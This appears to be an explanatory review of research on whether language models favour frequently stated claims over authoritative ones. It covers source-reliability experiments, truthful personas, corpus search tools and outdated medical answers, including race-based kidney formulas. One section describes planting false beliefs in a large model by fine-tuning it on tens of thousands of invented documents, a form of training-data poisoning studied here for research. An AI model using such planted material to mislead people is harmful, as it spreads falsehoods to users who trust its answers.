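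Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant" and show their sizes only in graphs. The differences were larger when they asked directly whose name a string stood for. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights. A much smaller model trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed a weak effect, so the effect does not require pretraining on ordinary language.

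In another version, the tags were right only most of the time. When the good tag was 95% reliable, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. The tag's general reliability outweighed the evidence about the particular definition. This tendency would help a model keep a guideline's view when popular opinion disagrees, but it would also preserve the guideline's mistakes.

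When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model unexpectedly did better with definitions that carried the new tag than with those that carried the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two training stages. On that test, the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more clearly than to favour the reliable one.

The researchers propose two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights. The first stage may train the model so that a definition with the reliable tag pushes the weights in much the same direction as questions about that person. Learning a new definition with that tag would then also improve the answers. Measurements of the gradients partly support this. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as the explanation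 predicts, but they also lowered accuracy in general, so the cause remains uncertain.

The other explanation is that the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tags and learns to retrieve the reliable ones. A simple classifier could not identify the tag a definition had carried from the model's internal activity, at least with the usual word order. The model therefore probably does not look up the tag when it answers, though it may still retrieve information only from where it stores reliable definitions.

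*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring that a source is reliable, because this would explain why the source's statements fit other facts in the training data. It counts a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues as a second demonstration. But a source can also appear reliable because it repeats what many others wrongly believe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

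### Do models group authors into truthful and untruthful types?

A model can learn about newspapers from a reliable one, but it also encounters unfamiliar sources and subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors who write alike and tend to be right about the same things. They call such a group a persona. A model could infer from a prompt that a truthful persona would write the answer, then answer as that persona would, even on a subject it had not seen that persona write about.

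Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, a LLaMA model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions, on questions from TruthfulQA. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, using its internal activity after it had read the question but before it had answered. The classifier's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. This was better than guessing, but the classifier may have recognized from the wording which questions invite mistakes.

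They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. An automatic grader rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74.4% after. Fine-tuning on false answers instead reduced the figure to 9.8%. Training separately on two ordinary question-and-answer collections gave 24.4% and 37.8%, so practice at answering questions did not explain the gain. Because the test questions concerned different facts, the researchers attribute the improvement to a general switch between personas.

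A simpler possibility is that the model learned to reject false assumptions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions rest on one and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful responses only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%. This set therefore gives stronger evidence that a model can generalise towards falsehood than towards truth.

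The researchers then trained small models from scratch on equations, each labeled with the imaginary author who wrote it. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. In another, each author was right about some operators and wrong about others.

Joshi and colleagues tested how a model would interpret an operator for authors whom the training text had never shown using it. When the training text contained a consistently truthful group of authors, the model used the operator's true meaning for an author who had been truthful about everything else. Without that group, it used the false meaning for the same author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about that operator. The model generalised from similar authors, which led to the truth only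 when truthful authors resembled one another.

Simple classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from inside these models, whichever author the equation named. Pham and colleagues found something similar with contradictory biographies. If a large model also holds both answers, fine-tuning may only need to change which one it gives.

### Truth without stylistic clues

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) used training examples without authors or authorial styles. Each example contained two unrelated statements, which were either both correct or both given random answers. A model that recognises the first as false should therefore lower its confidence in the usual answer to the second.

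The benefit depends on *p*, the share of examples that are true. When there are very many possible false answers, recognising a false example lowers the loss on the second answer by

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The entropy of whether an example is true is 0.693 nats when half the examples are true and only 0.056 nats when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned the distinction. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches and began to separate true examples from false ones after about 7,500.

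In this experiment, "true" means the answer that appears most often for a subject. If most sources in a model's training text said that saw palmetto works, the same mechanism would treat a page that denied it as false. The model could then be less confident in accurate statements later on the page.

A larger model behaved as this account predicts. When Ravfogel and colleagues placed two sentences before a statement, Llama 3 8B gave the statement's correct ending 4.55 times less probability if those sentences were false than if they were true. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with true statements tended to restore some of that probability. The statements were all about the languages people speak, so the size of the effect may differ for other subjects.

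The researchers also looked for clusters of falsehood in 2,913 news articles. Two events from the same article both had the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of two cancelled concerts would count as a cluster, so the clusters are poor evidence that some authors are less truthful than others.

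### Does credibility matter in larger models?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counter-evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents supporting false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible had no strong effect on whether the model adopted the claim. Writing the documents in everyday language weakened their effect somewhat, but consistent and direct support for the claim mattered more. Even documents marked as false shifted the model's answers.

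These results need not contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose sources disagreed within the same training text. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed. The model had learned the correct baking temperature earlier, but nothing in the new documents supported it, so the model had little reason to compare the credibility of sources. Preferences found in small, artificial experiments may also fade in a larger model trained on more realistic documents. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

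None of these experiments varied how often a source agreed with other text in a large model's pretraining data. Li and colleagues ruled out such a test because of its cost, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy data. Joshi and colleagues trained models from scratch, as did Ravfogel and colleagues, but the models were tiny and their training text was far simpler than the web. It is therefore plausible but unproven that models learn during pretraining to prefer formal text because such text agrees with the majority.

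Researchers could test this directly by pretraining several models on nearly the same web text, changing only how often journal articles agree with other pages. They could then add a new claim in one article and the opposite claim in one, ten or a hundred forum posts. The number of posts needed to reverse each model's answer would measure how much weight it gives authority relative to frequency. Adding web addresses to the training text would show whether labeling sources more clearly raises that number.

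## How can one show that frequency caused a wrong answer?

Frequency caused a wrong answer if the model would have answered correctly after training on text that differed only in how often it stated each competing view. Testing this directly requires retraining the model on altered text. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial model and can rarely afford it with a large open one, so researchers also look for the effect of frequency in existing text.

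### Four research designs

The simplest method is to count how often facts appear in a model's training text and compare the counts with the model's answers. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does this with Wikipedia, checking sentence by sentence whether the text expresses a fact and then grouping facts by frequency. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency predicted how likely the open model OLMo was to recall it, both across languages and within them. Such correlations are consistent with a causal effect but cannot establish one. For example, facts about France appear more often than facts about Tuvalu, but they probably also appear in more fine-tuning examples. These studies also count only the correct fact, but to explain a popular error, researchers have to count the error too.

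Another design uses questions that have both an old and a current correct answer. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane's reviewers had changed their conclusion. A model that gives the old conclusion may have learned it from text written before the change. The eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of the questions, but a model guessing evenly among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would give it on 33.3%. Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that faulty logic or a misread question can also lead to the old verdict, although outdated references were the most common reason in the explanations they read. Even a clear preference for old answers would not show that frequency caused it, so the researcher still has to count how often each answer appears in the training text.

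An experimenter can change frequency directly by planting claims in the training text. If the experimenter chooses at random which claims get more copies, other differences between the claims should balance out. Krestnikov's experiments showed that the score must then cover every possible error. Krestnikov also trained each main version with four random seeds, which showed how much the result varied by chance.

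Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about each false claim. Models began to adopt the claims after 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. To compare repeated text with new wording, the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but belief in one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. *FictionalQA* (2025), which trained models on invented events, likewise found that varied documents taught facts better than structured lists did. Fifty reprints of a press release may therefore have less effect than fifty people making the same claim in their own words.

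The weakness of planting is that an effect found in a small or briefly fine-tuned model may be larger or smaller in a commercial one. Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five open models with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. A university group could train several versions with different counts, or add documents and resume training from a checkpoint.

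### Estimating causes without retraining

The remaining design imitates an experiment without changing the text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied it to 32 models of an older type, including BERT, that fill in a blank in a sentence. They asked whether a model chooses the answer that appears most often in the same sentence as the subject, whatever the sentence is about. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together.

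The researchers first drew a diagram of what they believed influenced what. It identified the confounders, meaning variables that affect both the supposed cause and the answer. If *z* stands for the confounders' values, the probability of an answer *Y* after setting a cause *X* to a chosen value is

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

They compared cases only within groups that had the same confounders, then averaged the results across groups, weighting each group by its size. They paired each subject's most frequent companion with its second most frequent. They also included sentences about a different relation, such as who bought a web browser instead of who developed it. A model that used the whole sentence should change its answer in these cases.

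Appearing with the subject more often than any other answer raised an answer's chance of being chosen by BERT-base by an estimated 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 retrained versions, with little variation between them, and was close to zero in untrained models with random weights. But it was an estimated 5.8 points in RoBERTa, a related model that the researchers trained on the same text. The effect also varied by topic, from about 58 points for capitals to almost nothing for occupations.

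These estimates depend on the diagram. They are valid only if the researchers measured every variable that affects both the counts and the answers, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues call "strong and untestable". They did not calculate how much a missing variable could change the results, leaving that to later work. For a health myth, a likely missing variable is its intuitive appeal. People repeat appealing ideas more often, and a model may also infer them more easily from other things it has learned. Counting sentences in which two terms appear together is also a much looser measure than counting sentences that state the claim.

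*Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout their training, describes a 2024 method for causal experiments on word-for-word memorisation. The paper still finds "significant and very basic gaps" in researchers' understanding of memorisation.

### How to search a training corpus

A program that read through trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Take a corpus that consists of "it works it fails it works". The sorted list is:

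1. fails it works
2. it fails it works
3. it works
4. it works it fails it works
5. works
6. works it fails it works

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. "It works" begins lines 3 and 4, so the count is two. The program finds the ends of the block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase in a corpus of that size takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

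The public version covers several open collections, including Dolma, a training corpus for OLMo models. It can search for phrases together, such as "saw palmetto" and "prostate", but infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists limits on these searches. By default, the phrases must be no more than 100 tokens apart. If one phrase has over 50,000 matches, the program estimates the total from a sample, and the estimate for "birds" and "oil" might even be zero.

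A researcher also has to search the text the model was trained on. Vladika and colleagues searched a related corpus, version 1.7 of Dolma, to explain OLMo 2's answers. The infini-gram documentation lists a different and larger collection as that model's training text.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, from a model's answer to its training text. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text and keeps the most distinctive. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. For an OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training in about 4.5 seconds. This can show that a sentence existed in the training text but not how common it was, because a stretch with eleven matches and one with eleven thousand both return ten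 documents. The developers also warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the answer.

### Why counting phrases is not counting claims

An exact search for "saw palmetto shrinks the prostate" misses a page that says *Serenoa repens* reduces prostate size. It also counts as support a page that says "there is no good evidence that saw palmetto shrinks the prostate". A page that quotes the myth to refute it may contain the phrase more often than a page that promotes it.

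Searching for a name alone can return irrelevant passages, because a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. Gottesman and colleagues compared their marked-up Wikipedia with ordinary text search for passages about a given person, place or organisation. At least 97% of the passages from their index were relevant, compared with 84% for an exact search on the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. Searches can also miss copies that have been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to trace longer pieces of copied code after someone had renamed the variables.

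Newer search tools allow for differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and accepts substituted, added or missing words. It measures similarity of meaning word by word, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 out of 1. A search loose enough to match a paraphrase can therefore also match a different claim.

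In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) had a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". On a standard set of 301 queries, this raised the share of relevant documents the search could find from 69.6% to 85.0%. For the hardest tenth of queries, the share was only 45%. Before filtering, the search matched about 3.8 million documents per query, of which 228 on average were relevant. Relevant documents can take either side of a question, so somebody has to read a sample and record what each document claims.

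A measure of frequency should record both the total number of statements, including copies, and the number of distinct texts, because the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that repetition and variety can have different effects. The total should also include any times the developer repeated a source during training.

### A protocol for any subject

The following procedure combines counting with paired answers and suits medicine, popular beliefs and programming alike.

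1. Collect candidate questions and fix the authoritative answer to each from a dated source, such as a guideline or manual, that appeared at least a year before the model's cutoff. Leave out questions on which current authorities disagree.
2. Search the training text broadly for each question and draw a random sample of the relevant documents. Two readers who have not seen the model's answers should sort them by stance: for one answer, for the other, undecided, or quoting a claim to refute it.
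3. Use these counts to pick out the conflict questions. Match each with a control question on the same topic where the majority and the authority agree. If possible, the authoritative answer should appear about equally often in the text for both, so that the control mainly lacks a popular rival.
4. Ask every question in several neutral phrasings and sample several answers to each. Greedy decoding would hide how close the two answers were. Grade each answer as majority, authoritative or other.
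5. Test whether the balance of the counts predicts the answers, using a regression that holds topic and difficulty constant.

For the last step, let *M* be the number of statements of the majority view, *A* the number of statements of the authoritative view and *p* the probability that the model gives the majority answer when it gives one of the two. A suitable model is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*M*/*A*) + *c* × difficulty + a term for each topic

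The coefficient *b* measures how strongly the answers follow the counts. It would be 0 if the counts made no difference and 1 if the model sampled its answers in exact proportion to the counts. A negative *a* would mean the model tends to favour the authoritative answer when both views are equally common.

The measure of a question's difficulty should not depend on the myth. One can measure how often another model answers correctly with the authoritative source in its prompt. This is better than using the share of people who get the question wrong, because people have heard the myth too.

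The counts also contain errors. If 8 of 100 sampled documents give the authoritative answer and the other 92 give the majority answer, the estimated ratio is 11.5:1, but the 95% interval runs from about 6:1 to 23:1. Random errors like this tend to bias *b* towards zero, so a weak result may only mean that the sample was too small. Running the regression twice, once with refutations counted on the authoritative side and once without them, also helps, because Slocum and colleagues found that even documents marked as false shifted a model's answers.

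### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 200 conflict questions and 200 controls, with one graded result per question:

| | Authoritative answer | Majority answer, where different | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict questions | 88 (44%) | 92 (46%) | 20 (10%) |
| Controls | 184 (92%) | – | 16 (8%) |

The model is right 48 percentage points less often on the conflict questions. The standard error of this difference is

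√(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.44 × 0.56/200) = 0.04

which gives a 95% interval of 40 to 56 points. The calculation treats the questions as independent. If thirty of them concerned the same supplement, the interval should be wider. Asking each question in five phrasings would make the individual grades more reliable, but it would not turn 200 questions into 1,000.

The majority answer also accounts for 92 of the 112 errors on conflict questions, or 82%, with an interval of 74% to 88%. If these were multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, random errors would fall on the majority answer about 33% of the time.

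The data do not show that the model prefers the majority to the authority. The two shares differ by 2 points, with an interval from 11 points in favour of the authority to 15 in favour of the majority, which is consistent with a preference in either direction.

Suppose the regression covers the 180 conflict questions on which the model gave one of the two answers, and *b* is 0.5, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.8. A tenfold increase in *M*/*A* then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 10 to the power of 0.5, or about 3.2, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.3. If *a* is −1 for a typical question, the two answers are equally likely when ln(*M*/*A*) is 2, that is, when the majority view appears about seven times as often.

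A researcher could conclude that this model does much worse when a popular answer competes with the authoritative one, and that its answers follow the relative counts after allowing for topic and difficulty. Frequency would be a likely cause, but the intuitive appeal of the popular answers could explain part of the pattern. The result would not show that frequency caused any particular answer. It also would not mean that models give the popular wrong answer to 46% of everyday questions, because the researcher chose questions where the popular and authoritative answers conflict.

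### Other explanations to rule out

| Other explanation | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | A guess happens to match the majority answer | Compare with the rate expected from guessing, and include wrong options that are plausible but rare |
| Knowledge cutoff | The model never saw the authoritative source | Use older sources, and repeat the test on a model with a later cutoff |
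| Difficulty | Conflict questions are harder to understand or reason about | Put the authoritative source in the prompt and see whether the errors remain |
| Answer format | The order or wording of the options favours one answer | Shuffle the options and also ask for answers in the model's own words |
| Closed training data | The counts come from text the model did not train on | Repeat the study on an open model and count in several corpora |
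| Later training | Fine-tuning changed which answer the model gives | Compare the finished model with its pretrained version |

The training data of most commercial models is not public. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes open datasets as only "some proxy" for what the leading models learn from. Another proxy is a web crawl. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers a searchable copy of the January 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web. The crawl contains about 3 billion documents. Developers filter such crawls before training, which may change the share of documents supporting each view. A question is safer to use if the same view is in the majority in every corpus the researcher can search.

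A model's internals may also indicate how often a term appeared in its training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how consistently models represent relations such as that between a country and its capital. They could use these measurements to predict a term's frequency in pretraining, with low error even for a model trained on different text. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial chatbots. It also estimates the frequency of terms, not of claims about them.

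Fine-tuning can hide a preference for the majority view or create one. If a pretrained model continues a neutral sentence about saw palmetto with the majority view but the finished chatbot gives the authoritative answer, the majority view may still be in the chatbot's weights. If only the finished chatbot gives the majority view, the fine-tuning examples are a more likely source than the web. Researchers can check this with OLMo 2, because its searchable training text includes the 1.7 million documents used in fine-tuning.

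If the effect remains after these checks, researchers can test it directly on an open model. They can take a checkpoint, choose half of the conflict questions at random, and continue training with extra documents that give the authoritative answers to those questions. For the other half, they add the same amount of text on unrelated subjects. If the answers improve more for the chosen half, the added text caused the difference. Adding some of the documents as exact copies and others as paraphrases would show how much of the effect depends on repetition alone.

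## Do models give outdated medical advice because more has been written about it?

If models follow the most common view, they should often repeat medical advice that doctors have dropped but old articles still give. The changed Cochrane conclusions that Vladika and colleagues collected slightly support this idea. A 2026 study of clinical guidelines seems to contradict it, since models were much more accurate on current guidelines than on superseded ones.

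### Questions whose answers have changed

Vladika and colleagues built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. A physician and a researcher with a background in biomedical engineering checked a sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

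Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512. Those 512 make up a second collection, MedChangeQA, in which the two annotators checked every verdict by hand. One question is whether probiotics prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, in very premature babies. In 2014 the reviewers concluded that they do and called for a change in practice. In 2023 they said large, high-quality trials were needed first. Mistral 24B, an open model, answered that probiotics help and cited the 2014 review. All the models in the study had a 2023 cutoff, so Mistral's training data may have contained little about the newer review.

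Eight models answered the 512 questions from stored knowledge. The researchers scored each model's answers twice, once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. For the verdict "supported", precision (*P*) is the share of the model's "supported" answers that were right, and recall (*R*) is the share of supported questions that the model labelled "supported". F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), averaged over the three verdicts.

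| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | F1, outdated verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Recall, outdated verdicts | Recall, latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 35.5 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
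| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.7 |

Qwen had the largest gap in favour of the outdated verdicts, with an F1 score 4.8 points higher on them than on the latest ones. Llama and OLMo did better on the latest verdicts, Llama by the wider margin of 7.4 points. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models had memorised outdated knowledge.

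### How much of this could be guessing?

A model that guessed at random among the three verdicts on all 512 questions would have about a 95% chance of giving the outdated one between 29.3% and 37.4% of the time. Only DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Mistral gave it more often.

But a model may not guess evenly among the labels. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict on 237 questions and the latest verdict on 160. A model that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict on 46.3% of the questions, more than any of the eight models did. Its F1 would be 5.2 points higher on the outdated verdicts than on the latest ones. A model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest verdicts. A bias toward one label could therefore produce F1 differences as large as most of those in the table.

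Average recall is a fairer measure here, because a model whose answers don't depend on the question will average about 33.3%, whichever verdict it gives most often. Six of the eight models still had higher recall on the outdated verdicts, and the average difference across all eight was about 2.5 percentage points, which is some evidence of outdated knowledge. But no model's recall exceeded 40% on either set, so the models had learned little about the old verdicts or the new ones.

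Outdated answers are also harder to identify when the older verdict was "not enough information". Because the old and latest verdicts always differ, the label counts imply that 237 questions moved from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, 160 moved the other way, and 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted". In one of the 237, the reviewers found little direct evidence in 2006 on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria where it is common. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs were beneficial. A model that answers "not enough information" might be repeating the 2006 review, or it might just be unsure. Llama answered that the drugs were not recommended, which neither edition had concluded.

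### Older reviews are more common in the training text

Vladika and colleagues looked for a cause by searching Dolma, the open corpus associated with OLMo, for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. The researchers suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, so models may learn them better. The average F1 of five models on the full collection also fell with publication year, and it was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. A 2023 cutoff cannot explain low scores on reviews from 2017 or 2018.

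This is a correlation across years, and other things may have changed over the same period. Newer reviews might ask narrower questions, or reach one of the three verdicts more often. Counting titles also measures how often people mention a review, not how often they state its conclusion. When an update keeps the old title, the search counts mentions of both editions together.

The researchers had corpus counts for only one of the eight models, OLMo, and it fits the explanation poorly. It gave the fewest outdated answers and did slightly better on the latest verdicts.

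The biomedical models PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral had further training on medical papers but still leaned towards the outdated verdicts. Each mentioned Cochrane in more than 2,000 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o did so in two answers. A collection of medical papers contains the old editions of a review as well as the new one, so training on authoritative text does not by itself favour the current view.

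The researchers also tried a simple form of retrieval with five of the models. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each question and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. F1 on the latest verdicts rose by between 3.2 points (DeepSeek) and 16.2 points (Qwen), but the highest score was still only 42.2. The first result could have been an older edition or a paper on a related question, so the test doesn't show how well the models would have done if the prompt had included the latest review.

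A stronger test would count the documents supporting the old and new verdicts on each of the 275 questions where the older review reached a definite one. The most informative questions would be those where the older verdict is the less common one, such as those about an old treatment that few people ever wrote about or a reversal that made headlines. If models gave the old answer only where it was also the more common one, frequency would be a much better explanation than age.

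### Models know current guidelines better than old ones

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive guidelines from the same medical society on the same topic. They used language models to find recommendations that had changed and to write a multiple-choice question about each change. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions. Each question describes a patient and names the society and the year of its newer guideline. The answer choices are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

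The 14 models chose the newer recommendation 45% to 71% of the time and the older one 8% to 27% of the time. The remaining answers were "I don't know" or invalid. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Newer recommendation | Older recommendation | Either of the other wrong answers | Older recommendation as a share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 85% |
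| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 64% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of wrong answers that gave outdated advice. It would be about 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options, but it was between 55% and 85% across all 14 models. Outdated advice was therefore the most common kind of error, even though current advice was the most common answer. Models may have chosen the outdated advice more often partly because it was once real medical practice, while a language model generated the other two wrong options.

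Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. Accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the newer guidelines. In one run, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on the newer guidelines and 37.7% on the older ones. One search system raised its score on the older guidelines to 51.9%. Another raised it to 43.6% but slightly lowered its score on the newer ones. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with conflicting web pages.

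In a further test, the researchers asked whether a recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. In another 12.7% it endorsed the new recommendation and rejected the old one in every year, but it never endorsed the old one and rejected the new one in every year. These percentages are rough because they imply a sample of about 55 guideline pairs.

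Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models lose historical knowledge. A model could also retain an old recommendation but not the year of the guideline that contained it. Few people ask a chatbot what a medical society recommended in 2015, so a low score on such questions is weak evidence of what advice a patient would get.

### How both results can be true

Vladika and colleagues asked for a verdict on the evidence without giving a date, and models may find it hard to distinguish "supported" from "not enough information". Guan and colleagues instead asked about a specific treatment decision and named a society and a year. Such a prompt resembles the medical literature more than a health website, so models may answer with the view that is common in the literature.

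Old advice is also not always the most common advice. Some of the newer guidelines in TempoMed-Bench date from as early as 2008, so their recommendations have had plenty of time to spread. Suppose 500 pages a year repeat the current recommendation, and it changed in 2012 after seven years. The old recommendation has 3,500 pages, and the new one reaches the same number in 2019. If the change had come in 2022 instead, also after seven years, a model with a cutoff at the start of 2024 would have been trained on 3,500 pages with the old recommendation and only 1,000 with the new one.

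On this account, models should be weakest on recent changes and steadily better on older ones. Both studies found this pattern. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on the newer guidelines declined gradually with the year of publication, with no sudden drop at each model's cutoff. They also suggest that newer knowledge is rarer in the training text. Frequency could therefore make a model outdated on a guideline from last year but up to date on one from 2012. Neither team counted how often the training text stated each competing recommendation, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

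### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Adjusting kidney function estimates for race is a well-documented example of a superseded practice. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The multiplier turns an estimate of 55 into 64, which is above the usual cutoff of 60 for reduced kidney function, so it could delay a diagnosis. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation* reports that the American kidney societies and Britain's 2021 guideline both dropped the adjustment. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that European and American lung societies also endorsed lung function equations without race in 2023.

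Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the calculation of kidney function even when the question did not mention it. Some answers justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question specified a Black man or woman. All four described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist, but they correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains.

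Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed older, biased text because training does not assess the quality of research, and that human feedback may have corrected the answers on well-known sensitive topics. Frequency could explain why wording affected the lung answers, since text that discusses lung capacity and race together is likely to describe the old adjustment. But the knowledge cutoff explains some of the failures at least as well. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, around the time the kidney societies made their recommendation, and the lung societies endorsed the new equations in the year of the test.

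Later models are more informative. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to each model's answers, which gave the multiplier the model was in effect using for Black patients:

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
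|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

The versions of Claude and Gemini were from 2024, well after the equation changed. Claude's adjustment was larger than the one in the old equation, while Gemini's had almost disappeared. If both companies trained on broadly similar web text, the number of pages describing each formula cannot explain the whole difference. Data selection and later training may have mattered as much, but neither company has published enough about them to check.

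Evidence on newer models is encouraging but mostly indirect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* lists results for 13 models on 167 items, in which the model judges whether a medical answer relies on harmful race-based reasoning. It marks the test as saturated because scores are too high to separate the best models. But a model that can spot such reasoning in someone else's answer might still use it in its own.

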